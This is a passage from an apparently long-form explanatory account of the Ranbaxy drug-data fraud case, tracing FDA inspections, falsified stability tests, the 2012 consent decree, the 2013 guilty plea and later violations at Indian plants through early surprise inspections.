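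There are several possible reasons for this. Ranbaxy may have prepared Dewas better, since its e-mails show it feared an inspection there most. It may already have moved much of the US work elsewhere, leaving fewer of the records FDA inspectors would ask to see. The worst falsehoods Kumar's team found were in applications to other countries, so an FDA inspector checking the files for US drugs at Dewas might not have seen them.

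## 2006 to 2009: from inspection findings to import alert

The refrigerators at Paonta Sahib gave the FDA good reason to distrust Ranbaxy's stability data, but they did not prove that the company had lied. The agency took another three years to say publicly that Ranbaxy had lied. On February 25, 2009, Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug center, wrote to Malvinder Singh, Ranbaxy's chief executive since 2006, that the company had submitted "untrue statements of material fact" in drug applications. She also placed the plant under the Application Integrity Policy.

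### Where the evidence came from

The FDA's letter gives seven examples of false or missing information. Inspectors found two of them in the plant, and the other five came from documents Ranbaxy sent to the agency.

| Problem | How it came to light | When the FDA had the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Samples in refrigerators, missing from the logbooks | FDA inspection | February 2006 |
| False test dates for fluconazole, ciprofloxacin and another drug | FDA staff read Ranbaxy's corrections | August 2006 |
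| 239 refrigerated samples from studies for US applications | Ranbaxy's audit | July 2007 |
| Wrong dates and results in reports on those samples | Ranbaxy's audit | July 2007 |
| Thousands of errors in approved and pending applications | Ranbaxy's audit | July 2007 |
| Conflicting "corrected" reports, and a failed result reported as a pass | FDA staff compared Ranbaxy's filings | November 2007 |
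| Signatures of absent employees | FDA inspection | March 2008 |

Ranbaxy was reluctant to give the FDA its audits. The June 2006 warning letter put a hold on new approvals for drugs made at Paonta Sahib. To persuade the FDA to lift it, the company described 12 audit reports by the consulting firm Parexel and disclosed parts of them, according to the drug industry publication Scrip. In November 2006 Singh led a delegation to the agency's headquarters. Eban writes that officials refused to lift the hold and asked to see the audits, which Ranbaxy said were confidential.

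The hold gave the FDA some leverage. Ranbaxy lost an application for the antibiotic clarithromycin, which it could otherwise have sold from early 2008, because it would not submit the audits, according to a court ruling quoted in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Parexel audit reports come under scrutiny thanks to Ranbaxy’s FDA lawsuit* (2015). Ranbaxy and a consultant checked the stability data, and the company's lawyer sent the FDA the results in July 2007.

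On July 3, 2008, the government asked a federal court to enforce subpoenas against Ranbaxy and Parexel, according to Karst's *FDA/DOJ Ranbaxy Investigation Bleeds Over to Capitol Hill* (2008). A source told PharmAsia News that the government dropped the request in October after receiving documents that satisfied it (*Two Months On, U.S. DOJ Withdraws Motion Against Ranbaxy*, 2008).

### What the audit admitted

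On the third day of the 2006 inspection, Ranbaxy counted 239 refrigerated samples from studies for US applications. Its auditors later checked 129 of them; the rest belonged to discontinued studies. All 171 test reports on the 129 samples gave the wrong date for the analysis. The auditors also found 122 results that did not match the raw data.

A separate check of 15 approved applications turned up 1,676 errors, or about 112 per application. In pending applications the auditors found 2,257 wrong test dates and errors in 1,385 entries for test results.

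These totals mix trivial and serious mistakes. Copying 99.1% as 99.2% would count as one error, and so would changing a failing result to a pass. The audit also reported that the laboratory had done every required test on the 129 samples and that all the results were within specification. If that is right, Ranbaxy misreported tests of these samples but did not invent them, which is less serious than what Thakur alleged about the company as a whole. Ranbaxy and its paid consultant had an interest in reaching that conclusion but not in admitting to 171 wrong dates, so the admission is stronger evidence.

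The false dates are also harder to excuse than the copying errors, because random mistakes would have left some dates correct. FDA staff noticed that Ranbaxy had often tested samples weeks or months later than it had reported. It sometimes ran the three-, six- and nine-month tests on the same day or within a few days of each other. In August 2006, Ranbaxy corrected such dates for the antifungal drug fluconazole and the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, but its later annual reports to the FDA on both drugs still gave the old, false dates.

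Some of this may have a fairly innocent explanation. The laboratory had too few people to do its stability tests, so it might have refrigerated samples until somebody could test them, then recorded the due dates as the test dates. Even so, a reviewer in the United States would have seen a testing program that ran on schedule when the real one was months behind.

The corrections were not reliable either. Ranbaxy sent the FDA two sets of corrected reports on the same batches of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. In the July 2007 set, sent to the division that oversees manufacturing, Ranbaxy disclosed that staff had refrigerated some samples for up to 116 days. The November set, sent to the generic drugs office, did not mention refrigeration and gave some different test dates and results. In both sets, one employee had prepared each report, another had checked it and a third had approved it. The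 FDA discovered the conflict only by comparing what the two offices had received.

In a pending application for another drug, Ranbaxy had stated that a batch passed a test for a particular impurity, but the corrected data put the impurity over the limit. Ranbaxy told the FDA that none of its corrections affected its conclusions about the drug's stability, but it also withdrew the type of packaging involved. The FDA replied that the failing result would have changed the conclusion if the company had kept that packaging.

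### What a refrigerator can hide

Unrecorded cold storage can make a drug look more stable than it is. Suppose a drug starts with 100% of its labeled amount, loses 0.5 percentage points a month at room temperature, and must contain at least 95% after a year. At 12 months it contains 94% and fails. If the sample instead spends six of those months in a refrigerator, where it loses almost nothing, it contains about 97% and passes. The company could then claim a one-year shelf life for a drug that falls below the limit after ten months at room temperature.

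The FDA's letter does not show that this happened at Ranbaxy. Ranbaxy estimated that 67 of the samples had spent between 2 and 201 days in the refrigerators, so a stay of six months was possible. But staff refrigerated the samples after removing them from the stability chambers, and the effect depends on when they removed them. If they removed a sample on time, at 12 months, and kept it cold until the laboratory could test it, the result would still be about 94%, and only the test date would be wrong. If they removed it at six months, refrigerated it for another six and called it a 12-month sample, the result would be 97%.

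A laboratory with good records can easily tell these cases apart, but Ranbaxy had only its estimates.

The same doubt affects the tests done on a single day. Samples of the imaginary drug that had spent three, six and nine months in the chamber would contain 98.5%, 97% and 95.5%, even if the laboratory tested them all at once. If all three had spent only three months there, each would contain about 98.5%, and the drug would seem hardly to change. The laboratory could then greatly overestimate the shelf life, even if it measured every tablet correctly.

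### Supervisors who were not there

In March 2008 two FDA inspectors, Jose Hernandez and Susanna Ford, spent five days at Batamandi, a newer unit of the Paonta Sahib plant. They checked the signatures in manufacturing records against the log that security guards kept at the gate. This was similar to comparing a batch record with an inventory card in 1989, but the guards did not make drugs and probably did not know that their log could matter to the FDA.

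According to FDA's *Warning Letter* (2008) on the unit, the inspectors found 14 cases in which employees had signed that they had checked equipment cleaning, although the log did not show them at the unit that day. In four more cases, a supervisor had signed for manufacturing steps while absent. In another three, employees had signed for work done after they had left for the day.

Ranbaxy's explanations made things worse. It wrote that the guards' handwritten log was never meant to be accurate, but in the same paragraph it relied on the log to show that one employee had been present on other days. It said another employee had believed he could check work without being there and had asked a colleague to bring the records to him at the main plant. For a third employee, it admitted the absence but gave no explanation.

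Some of these people may have misunderstood the rules. A second signature for a step such as weighing an ingredient is supposed to mean that someone else watched the work and could have caught a mistake. An employee who thinks of it as paperwork may not feel he is lying when he signs at another site. But a misunderstanding would not explain the three cases in which people signed for work done after they had gone home. Ranbaxy said it had interviewed those employees and that they had been present, but it sent the FDA no record of the interviews.

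Ranbaxy made the batches in July and August 2006, just after the first warning letter and while it was preparing its reply. The letter was about stability testing, so the company may have been trying to fix its laboratory while its production staff carried on as before.

Ranbaxy withdrew the application and wrote a new procedure requiring people to be present for the work they checked. The procedure also let workers record data on blank paper if the official form was not available and copy it out later. The FDA objected to this too. Par's research staff had worked from scrap paper in the 1980s, which let them leave out failed tests.

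### Thirty-seven months

Inspectors' findings at Batamandi and Dewas in early 2008 led to the import alert that September, more than three years after Thakur first wrote to the agency.

| Date | Event | Months since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | Thakur contacts the FDA | 0 |
| February 2006 | FDA inspects Paonta Sahib | 6 |
| June 2006 | FDA sends its warning letter | 10 |
| February 2007 | Federal agents search Ranbaxy's US headquarters | 18 |
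| July 2007 | Ranbaxy sends the results of its stability audit | 23 |
| January to March 2008 | FDA inspects Dewas and Batamandi | 29 to 31 |
| September 2008 | FDA issues two more warning letters and the import alert | 37 |
| February 2009 | FDA applies the Application Integrity Policy | 42 |

In the June 2006 letter, the FDA had already warned Ranbaxy that it could refuse entry to the company's products, FDAnews reported. When a reporter asked in September 2008 why the agency had taken so long to stop imports, Deborah Autor, the drug center's head of compliance, said that the problems in 2006 had not been serious enough. The FDA had met with Ranbaxy several times and tried to help it correct them. After the 2008 inspections, the agency gave the company another chance to explain but was not satisfied with the answers.

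The last part of this delay is fairly easy to understand. Ranbaxy sent long written replies in April and May 2008, and the FDA said it needed substantial time to evaluate them because the problems were technically complex, particularly at Dewas. The two years before that are harder to justify, because working with a company on corrections makes much less sense if the company is dishonest than if it is disorganized. The agency already had an informant who had described deliberate fraud, and from August 2006 it had Ranbaxy's admission that some test dates were false.

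Ranbaxy's efforts to correct problems could also lead to new misconduct. In 2008 the company agreed to retest Sotret, its acne drug, and promised to be completely open about it. That October it bought 12 boxes of a competitor's version and did not report the purchase, although the drug's safety rules required it to. An executive carried the boxes to India in a suitcase. Eban could not establish what Ranbaxy did with them. Some former employees suspected that the company tested brand-name drugs brought in this way in place of its own. The FDA approved the new Sotret data, and within a year Ranbaxy had to start recalling the drug because it was again breaking down too quickly.

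Investigators also worried about losing the case. In 2006 the FDA agent handling it wrote to Thakur that proving even half of what he had told them would bring down the whole corporation, and that "to lose on a technicality would be a crime in itself." This was a good reason for prosecutors to move slowly, but a weaker one for leaving doubtful drugs on sale, because the FDA can stop imports without proving a crime.

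The criminal investigation may also have slowed outside scrutiny. On February 14, 2007, armed agents searched Ranbaxy's offices in Princeton, New Jersey, and took away computers. David Nelson, the House investigator who had exposed the 1980s scandal, called the FDA to ask about the search. Nelson told Eban that an assistant commissioner assured him it had nothing to do with drug quality. Nelson assumed it was about accounting fraud and dropped the matter.

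Nelson learned otherwise from the July 2008 court filing on the Parexel audits. In it the Justice Department wrote of "a pattern of systematic fraudulent conduct," including fabricated bioequivalence and stability data, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Dingell, Stupak to Investigate Ranbaxy Drug Approvals* (2008). The committee's chairman, John Dingell, who had led the 1989 hearings, opened an inquiry with a colleague on July 22. The import alert followed eight weeks later. Autor said the timing was unrelated to the criminal case, but did not discuss pressure from Congress.

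The FDA took another five months to apply the Application Integrity Policy. *FDA Halts Review of Drugs from Ranbaxy Plant* (Perrone, 2009) reports that regulators said they had only recently gathered enough evidence. But the agency had the documents behind six of its seven examples by November 2007. Its staff would have needed time to compare thousands of entries, and the 2008 evidence about absent supervisors showed that the problems went beyond stability testing. Even so, the policy requires only a significant question about a company's data, and 171 wrong dates in 171 reports would seem to raise one.

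### Approvals during the investigation

The FDA kept approving Ranbaxy's drugs during this period. By August 2008 it had approved 18 since the investigation began, and Ranbaxy was selling nine of them, according to Bloomberg's *18 Ranbaxy drugs get USFDA nod* (2008). The approved drugs included a generic version of the cholesterol drug Pravachol. In the spring of 2006 Edwin Rivera-Martinez, the FDA official who had first answered Thakur, wrote to him that the agency was "under a lot of pressure" to approve it. Eban found that the FDA had approved 11 of the 30 drugs covered by the import alert after Thakur first contacted the agency.

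Mary Pendergast, a former FDA deputy commissioner, thought the agency should have frozen all 18 approvals because it could not be confident the applications were accurate, according to PharmAsia News' *Former Official Faults U.S. FDA For Approving Ranbaxy Drugs*. The FDA's hold covered only applications that listed Paonta Sahib as the manufacturer. The agency told Perrone that it had inspected Ranbaxy's plants more than 20 times in four years without finding similar problems elsewhere.

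A hold on one plant was too narrow for the dishonesty Thakur and Kumar had described, which involved headquarters and dozens of countries. Clean inspections were not very reassuring either, since Paonta Sahib itself had apparently passed one in December 2004.

The FDA also did not fully apply the safeguards adopted after 1989. Congressional investigators found that it had carried out pre-approval inspections for only 17% of the Ranbaxy applications it had approved since January 2005. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Dingell, Stupak Respond to FDA’s Ranbaxy Announcement* (2008), the FDA had also let the company run key bioequivalence studies in its own facilities with its own clinicians. Independent laboratories were supposed to do this work after the earlier scandal.

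The FDA did not apply its own hold consistently. In February and June 2008 it gave tentative approval to Ranbaxy's copies of the heartburn drug Nexium and the antiviral Valcyte. Tentative approval means that an application is acceptable but patents or another company's exclusive rights still prevent sales. The first tentative approval came on February 5, while FDA inspectors were at the Dewas plant finding the violations described in the agency's *Warning Letter* (2008).

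In 2014 the FDA told Ranbaxy that the agency had made a mistake in both cases, because at least one plant named in the applications had not been compliant. Ranbaxy sued and lost. Judge Beryl Howell called the FDA's "consistent failure of policies and procedures" stunning, but also found that Ranbaxy had obstructed the agency "at nearly every turn", according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA wins Ranbaxy ANDA approval suit as judge raises ‘grave concerns’* (2015).

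### The exempt capsules and the drugs already sold

The import alert of September 16, 2008 covered more than 30 generic drugs from Dewas and Paonta Sahib. The FDA checked whether other manufacturers could supply these drugs and found that they could for all but ganciclovir capsules, an antiviral that only Ranbaxy supplied in the US. (The transcript of the agency's press briefing calls it acyclovir, which is a different drug.) The FDA therefore generally let the capsules in, but planned to require extra controls, probably including an outside expert to supervise and verify each batch before release.

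The alert also had no force outside the United States. Some drugs from these plants went to AIDS patients in poor countries under a US aid program, the patients Thakur had worried about most. The FDA told the program and WHO what it had found and left them to decide what to do.

The most heated dispute was over tablets that had reached American pharmacies. The FDA did not ask Ranbaxy to recall them and strongly advised patients to keep taking them. Its officials said they had no evidence of defective products or of harm, that samples from both plants had passed their tests, and that stopping treatment suddenly could be dangerous. In February 2009, even after the agency announced that Ranbaxy had falsified data, its deputy drug center director, Douglas Throckmorton, told Perrone, "We feel comfortable leaving those products on the market at this time."

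Nelson thought this was indefensible. He said that under its own rules the FDA should have made Ranbaxy recall all its drugs and resubmit every application, and he asked why "this company, of all companies" should be exempt. His investigators also asked the eight inspectors who had gone to India whether they would take Ranbaxy's drugs themselves, and by his account all of them said no. The inspectors had seen how the plants worked, but their answers come secondhand from a critic and are not evidence that particular tablets were bad.

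The absence of reported harm was fairly weak evidence for the FDA's position. At the September briefing, a reporter pointed out that patients would probably not notice if their pills were too weak. Throckmorton called this a good point and said it was why laboratory tests were so important.

The tests were better evidence, though Autor could not say at the briefing how many samples the agency had tested. Eban puts the number at close to 100. The Washington Times (2008) reported a Ranbaxy statement that the FDA had found no problems in more than 200 random samples. If 200 randomly chosen samples all pass, one can be about 95% confident that no more than 1.5% of the supply would fail the same test. With 100 samples, the figure is 3%. These results are less reassuring because the FDA's own analysis in 2006 had found that Sotret lost strength before its expiration date.

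The tests were also poorly suited to detecting this fraud. Ranbaxy's false data concerned how drugs aged, and a laboratory can learn little about that from fresh tablets. The imaginary drug that loses 0.5 points a month would still contain 98% after four months and pass, but it would fall below the limit within a year. To check the shelf life, the FDA would have had to test tablets close to expiry or repeat the stability studies.

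Nelson's demand was legally difficult to meet because the FDA could normally only request a recall. A bill then before Congress would have given the agency greater recall powers (Karst, 2009, *Ranbaxy’s Manufacturing Woes Deepen; FDA Invokes AIP Against Paonta Sahib Facility*). But the FDA could have made a public request, which few companies would have wanted to refuse. Since 1992, it had also had the power to suspend distribution of a company's generics if the company was under federal investigation and had made a pattern of false statements. That seems close to Ranbaxy's situation in February 2009, but the FDA did not mention this power when it announced its action.

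Actavis recalled drugs from its New Jersey plant in August 2008, after an earlier recall of a heart drug that could have been strong enough to kill, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Ranbaxy's problem was mostly false records. The FDA was willing to stop future shipments because of bad records, but the Actavis case suggests it wanted evidence of a bad product before it would disturb the existing supply.

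This distinction became less important as the stock ran down. Most of the pills from the two Indian plants had reached pharmacies months before February 2009, and patients had presumably taken many of them. Three drugs that Ranbaxy had tested at Paonta Sahib were still on sale because the company made them in New Jersey, where an import alert could not stop them. One was simvastatin, the drug with two conflicting sets of corrected reports. Regulators told Perrone that the company had probably retested the three drugs when it moved production to the United States.

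## 2010 to 2023: Ranbaxy's consent decree, guilty plea and repeated violations

By 2010 Ranbaxy could not ship drugs from Dewas and Paonta Sahib to the United States, apart from one exempt antiviral. But it still had the first claim to a generic version of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug that tens of millions of Americans took. The government wanted the company to accept a consent decree and seemed to have leverage, because Ranbaxy needed final approval for its Lipitor copy. Eban writes that the FDA sent a draft decree in August 2010 and that Ranbaxy's lawyers took six months to reply.

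The FDA approved Ranbaxy's generic version of Lipitor in November 2011. Ranbaxy announced that it had signed the decree on December 20. The two sides may have agreed on the main terms by November, but the FDA appears to have given up its best means of pressure before Ranbaxy signed.

### Generic Lipitor

An FDA spokesman told Eban that the agency has to judge an application on a "facility-specific basis" and that Ranbaxy's data problems had occurred at plants that did not make its Lipitor copy. This was true by then, but Ranbaxy had originally applied to make the drug at one of the Indian plants that the FDA later blacklisted. The agency let it change the application to name an American plant that was not under investigation.

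The FDA's approach had some merit. A well-run plant can make good tablets even if another plant with the same owner can't. Refusing Ranbaxy could also have delayed other companies' copies, because the FDA would have had to decide what happened to Ranbaxy's claim to 180 days of exclusive sales.

But moving production does not change who runs the company. Rajinder Kumar's 2004 report described false data in filings to more than 40 countries, which is hard to blame on one or two plants. In December 2009 the FDA also sent Ranbaxy a warning letter about its plant in Gloversville, New York, which had released drugs containing unexplained black particles. The agency wrote that the company's "attempts to make global corrections" had been inadequate.

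The government itself argued against judging Ranbaxy plant by plant. In January 2012, two months after the Lipitor approval, it told a federal court that the violations at Gloversville and three Indian plants were all similar. Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2012) said the violations showed that the company had not established management control over quality at these plants.

The decree also gave the Lipitor application special treatment. The decree's audit requirements covered pending and approved applications that had ever contained data from Paonta Sahib or Dewas, even if Ranbaxy had since replaced the data, but one sentence exempted the Lipitor application by number. This suggests that the requirements would otherwise have covered the application, or at least that someone worried they might.

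In November 2012 Ranbaxy found tiny glass particles in some of its Lipitor copies. It recalled millions of pills and halted production until March 2013. The FDA said the problem had nothing to do with how it had approved the drug. That is probably right, since a reviewer could not have found the glass by reading an application. The recall shows that moving to an American plant had not ended Ranbaxy's quality problems, but it is not evidence that the application was false. Vincent Fabiano, a former Ranbaxy vice president who had spoken to investigators, told Eban, "The real story is how poorly our government has responded to all of this."

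### New evidence about Dewas

The government's complaint also contained new evidence about Dewas, where the FDA had found no significant problems in 2006. It alleged that Ranbaxy had reported stability results 19 times, across at least five generic applications, when it had no samples to test. It also alleged that 110 times, across at least 15 applications, the company had not tested samples when it said it had. For at least 89 batches, according to the complaint, the tests were delayed one to 18 months past the reported dates.

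A staff shortage cannot explain a result for a sample that did not exist, though it might explain late testing. The allegation is consistent with the stability chief's e-mail of early 2005 about missing data.

Inspectors had come fairly close to discovering this in 2006, when they spent four days at Dewas and noted that it did not keep complete data from all its tests. The FDA did not treat this as significant at the time. The complaint attributes the agency's discoveries about Ranbaxy's data to inspections and "other means", but gives no details for Dewas. The FDA raised the matter with the company at a meeting in April 2011, more than five years after Dinesh Thakur had told the agency to look there.

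Ranbaxy neither admitted nor denied any of these allegations when it signed the decree.

### The terms of the decree

The government filed the decree in court on January 25, 2012. An official called it "groundbreaking in its international reach" in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*.

The *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2012), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, barred the Paonta Sahib and Dewas plants from making drugs for the American market until an outside manufacturing expert had certified each plant and the FDA had agreed in writing. The ban included drugs for the US program that supplied AIDS patients in poor countries, because the 2008 import alert could not stop those shipments. The Gloversville and Batamandi plants were no longer making drugs for the United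 States, but the same rules would apply to them if Ranbaxy wanted to start again.

Ranbaxy also had to withdraw every application containing data from Batamandi, where absent employees had signed production records. It could never apply to sell those drugs again. By August 2012, the FDA had withdrawn 27 generic applications at the company's request, according to Gaffney (2012), *Citing Consent Decree, Ranbaxy Withdraws Dozens of Generic Drug Registrations*.

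For the applications from Paonta Sahib and Dewas, Ranbaxy had to hire a second outside expert to look for false data. The expert first had to interview current employees, try to find former ones, and work out which managers had been in charge when the false data appeared and whether they still had any influence. The expert would then audit the applications under a plan the FDA had accepted. The FDA's Paul Vogel had recommended such interviews in 1990 because he distrusted audits that relied on a dishonest company's records.

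The expert sent reports to the FDA and Ranbaxy at the same time, had to tell the agency about any dispute with the company within 15 days, and could meet officials without Ranbaxy present. But Ranbaxy chose and paid the expert. For work done by outside contractors, the expert did not have to visit the laboratories or audit supporting data that Ranbaxy no longer held. An audit under these rules could have missed the identical graphs that a WHO inspector found at the contract laboratory Vimta in 2004.

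Ranbaxy generally had to withdraw any application in which the audit found an untrue statement, except for some in which it had replaced the false data before February 25, 2009, the date of the FDA's Application Integrity Policy letter. Any application from the two plants would lapse if the expert had not audited it within four years. Ranbaxy had often benefited from delay, because its approved drugs stayed on sale while it argued with the FDA, but now it could lose them by waiting.

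The decree also required Ranbaxy to set up an Office of Data Reliability in the United States to audit every application before filing, wherever the data came from. The head of the office could block an application, had to certify that its data were accurate, and ran a hotline for employees to report violations anonymously. On paper, this was much of the authority Kumar had asked the board for in 2004, but the head of the office reported to the managing director, who could have the most to gain from a quick filing.

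The decree set these consequences for further violations:

| What happens | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Ranbaxy breaks the rules at a covered plant | $15,000 a day plus $15,000 per violation, and twice the retail value of any illegal drugs it ships, up to $10 million a year in total |
| Ranbaxy makes an untrue statement in any application | Up to $3 million per statement and $30 million a year |
| The FDA finds an untrue statement in a new application that could earn 180-day exclusivity | Ranbaxy loses the exclusivity and must withdraw the application |
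| The FDA finds violations or false data at another Ranbaxy plant | The FDA can add the plant to the decree without a new lawsuit |
| The FDA decides that drugs must come off the market | It can order a recall, which Ranbaxy must begin within five business days |

The two yearly limits total $40 million, about 7% of what Ranbaxy earned from its Lipitor copy in the first six months. Losing exclusivity on a popular drug would cost much more. Ranbaxy gave up its claims to exclusivity on three drugs immediately and had to meet deadlines between December 2012 and September 2014 to keep its claims on five others. Gaffney (2012) reports in *DOJ Files 'Groundbreaking' Consent Decree Against Ranbaxy, Company Agrees to 'Remedy Deviations'* that the names of the first three were under seal.

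The FDA could now order Ranbaxy to recall drugs, whereas in 2009 it could normally only ask for a recall. Ranbaxy could challenge an order in court, but had to obey it in the meantime. Unlike in 2006, FDA inspectors could enter the covered plants without notice. They could also interview employees and copy records, and Ranbaxy had to pay $87.57 an hour for each inspector's time.

Ranbaxy could ask the court to end the decree only after the covered plants had met all its requirements and then complied continuously for five years.

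### What Ranbaxy admitted in 2013

On May 13, 2013, nearly eight years after Thakur first wrote to the FDA, Ranbaxy USA, an American subsidiary, pleaded guilty to seven felony counts, one of selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud, two of failing to file required reports, and four of making false statements to the FDA. The subsidiary paid a $130 million fine and forfeited another $20 million. Ranbaxy also paid $350 million to settle civil claims that government health programs had bought its substandard drugs. About $232 million of that went to the federal government and the rest to the states.

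The admissions confirmed much of what FDA staff had found in Ranbaxy's files. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*, the company admitted that its annual reports for 2006 and 2007 gave false dates for stability tests on four antibiotics from Dewas. It had done some of these tests late and bunched others together, as it had at Paonta Sahib. It also admitted not telling the FDA that it kept samples in a refrigerator.

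Ranbaxy had known about some of its problems for years. In 2003 and 2005, consultants it hired to audit the two plants told it about manufacturing violations. In January 2003 it learned that a batch of Sotret, its acne drug, had failed a test of how well it dissolved after accelerated aging, but it kept distributing the batch for 13 months. In the summer of 2007 it learned that batches of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, were failing tests and would not last as long as expected. It did not tell the FDA or begin a recall until October.

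The Sotret and gabapentin cases weaken the FDA's earlier reassurance that it had no evidence of defective products. Ranbaxy had such evidence. The law required it to report, within three working days, a failed test on a drug already on sale, but the FDA could not rely on a company that was hiding bad results to report them.

The plea was much narrower than Thakur's accusations. It named seven drugs, while the civil settlement covered 26. In its *State Settlement Agreement* with Connecticut, one of the agreements with individual states, Ranbaxy expressly denied everything beyond the conduct in the plea. According to *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*, by Florence, Luce and colleagues, Thakur's lawsuit had accused the company of using false data in applications for AIDS drugs, with the approval of senior managers in India and the United States. No court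 ruled on those claims. The plea also left out the most serious allegation about Dewas, that Ranbaxy had reported results for samples that did not exist.

Ranbaxy could afford the punishment. By the time of the decree, it had set aside $500 million, the full cost of the settlement. Florence and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, point out that the two sides agreed the crimes had earned the company $100 million, so the $130 million fine was at the low end of the range under federal sentencing rules.

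Prosecutors charged no current or former Ranbaxy executive. In the earlier generic drug scandal, 29 people had pleaded guilty or been found guilty by July 1992. Ranbaxy's consent decree bound three executives by name but did not require them to admit anything. It noted that two of them had taken their posts in 2010, after the events in the complaint.

The Skadden lawyers thought the plea would require the FDA to debar Ranbaxy, although they were unsure of the practical effect. But the FDA's debarment list still included no companies in early 2026. One possible reason is that the false statements were in annual reports on drugs the FDA had already approved, and the debarment law does not cover crimes that companies commit after approval.

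Thakur received about $48.6 million, or 21% of the federal share of the civil settlement. This was nearly 200 times the maximum reward for an informant under the 1992 law on generic drug fraud. He qualified by filing a suit on the government's behalf in April 2007, under a law that rewards people who expose false claims for government money. The prospect of a reward did not prompt his first messages to the FDA. He told Eban that until he found a lawyer in 2007, "I had no idea what a whistleblower was."

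### Mohali and Toansa

FDA inspectors visited another Ranbaxy plant, at Mohali in northern India, in September and December 2012. The plant made tablets and capsules and was not yet covered by the decree. In September 2013, four months after the guilty plea, the FDA used its new power to add Mohali to the decree and put the plant under an import alert. FDAnews' *FDA Adds Fourth Indian Site to Ranbaxy’s Consent Decree; Issues Import Alert* reports that Ranbaxy would need an outside audit of the plant before it could resume production for the United States. The decree let the FDA add a plant for manufacturing violations alone, so the addition of Mohali is not in itself evidence of false data there.

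The evidence from Toansa, a plant in Punjab, was more serious. In January 2014 inspectors went through about five months of archived files from its laboratory computers. They found that staff had repeatedly overwritten the raw data from tests "until acceptable results are achieved," according to the Form 483 quoted in *Do Indian Companies Have a Chronic Data Falsification Problem?* (Gaffney, 2014). The inspectors could not count how often this had happened because there was so much data.

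Repeating a test can make a substandard batch likely to pass. Suppose, for example, that a drug must contain at least 95% of its labeled amount, that a batch really contains 94.8%, and that measurements typically vary by half a percentage point. A single test would pass the batch about a third of the time. If the chemist can run the test up to five times and keep only a passing result, the chance of a pass rises to 88%. The report would show a real measurement of a real sample, and nothing in it would look suspicious.

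Inspectors also found that employees could delete raw data files and remove all evidence of a test. Files were missing from the archive. Inspectors saw signs that employees had prepared to fill in quality records later and backdate them. The FDA had warned Ranbaxy about a related weakness in 2009, when inspectors at Gloversville found that the company did not adequately control who could change computer records.

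Gaffney does not say whether Ranbaxy knew the inspectors were coming. The decree guaranteed unannounced visits only at covered plants, and Toansa was not yet covered. Advance notice would probably have helped staff hide the backdating more than the overwritten files. Staff can put away unfinished paperwork in a few minutes, but cleaning up five months of electronic files without leaving gaps is much harder.

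The FDA acted quickly this time. According to its *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*, it issued the Form 483 on January 11 and on January 23 ordered Toansa to stop production for the American market.

| Plant | Inspection | FDA blocks its drugs | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paonta Sahib | February 2006 | September 2008 | 31 months |
| Dewas | January and February 2008 | September 2008 | 7 months |
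| Mohali | September 2012 | September 2013 | 12 months |
| Toansa | January 2014 | January 2014 | 12 days |

The decree probably helped the FDA act faster at Toansa, but it can't be the only reason, because the FDA had the same powers over Mohali and took a year to use them. It could also have issued an import alert for Paonta Sahib in 2006 without a decree. The evidence from Toansa was unusually clear, and by 2014 Ranbaxy had pleaded guilty to lying about its tests, so the FDA had much less reason to spend months considering the company's explanations.

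The decree seems to have done less to change practices in Ranbaxy's laboratories. The Office of Data Reliability was responsible for auditing applications from every plant, including Mohali and Toansa, which the decree named. But the office checked only what Ranbaxy was about to send to the FDA. Plants also test many batches whose results never go into an application, and the office could do its job properly without examining those results. The decree required regular outside inspections only at covered plants.

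Ranbaxy's chief executive had called the affair a "legacy issue" when the government filed the consent decree in court in January 2012, but some of the violations at Toansa took place after that.

### The plants under Sun Pharma

Sun Pharma, another Indian drug maker, announced in 2014 that it would buy Ranbaxy, and completed the merger in March 2015. The decree remained in force under the new owner. Inspectors returned to the Mohali plant in November 2016, and on March 14, 2017 the FDA allowed the plant to resume production for the United States, three and a half years after stopping it.

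After this clearance, the FDA sent Sun a non-compliance letter about Mohali under the decree on May 4, 2023, according to the agency's list of actions. Ranbaxy had agreed to the decree more than 11 years earlier, and Mohali was the plant that had come closest to satisfying it. The FDA also sent Sun warning letters in 2015 and 2022 about its plant at Halol, which had never belonged to Ranbaxy.

The FDA's list shows no similar clearance for Paonta Sahib, Dewas, Batamandi or Toansa. The list records the agency's formal actions, so it doesn't establish whether the plants have closed, changed hands or are producing for other markets. The decree never stopped them from making drugs for patients in India. India's national drug regulator, G.N. Singh, said, "we cannot judge Ranbaxy by standards set up by the American drug regulator."

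## 2014 to 2026: unannounced inspections and how much fraud inspectors find

When Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in 2013, the FDA still gave most foreign drug plants weeks or months of notice before an inspection. American plants normally got none. A company could use the time to forge missing records, as Dinesh Thakur said Ranbaxy did, or to get rid of accurate ones.

Fresenius Kabi Oncology, an Indian company that made ingredients for cancer drugs, concealed records that would have shown its plant in Kalyani, West Bengal, was breaking FDA rules. Before an FDA inspection in January 2013, managers told employees to take some records out of the building and delete others from computers. In February 2021 the company agreed to plead guilty and pay $50 million, according to the Department of Justice. Destroying a record can be safer than forging one. In 1989 inspectors caught false batch records by comparing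 them with inventory cards and private notebooks, which they couldn't have done if those other records had been destroyed.

### Surprise visits in India

Altaf Lal, who took over the FDA's India office in mid-2013, wrote to headquarters that plants had drafted internal memos telling employees to create false records before inspections. Companies also helped arrange the inspectors' travel. According to Eban (2019), hotel staff passed on inspectors' itineraries, and executives from different companies shared information in a WhatsApp group. Some companies took inspectors golfing or to the Taj Mahal.

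Lal proposed giving companies short notice or none before every inspection in India, and FDA headquarters agreed in December 2013. The trial ran from January 2014 to August 2015, and companies got at most one business day's notice, according to GAO. Lal's colleague Atul Agrawal booked the inspectors' travel through the US embassy because staff in the FDA's India office had been leaking inspection plans to the industry.

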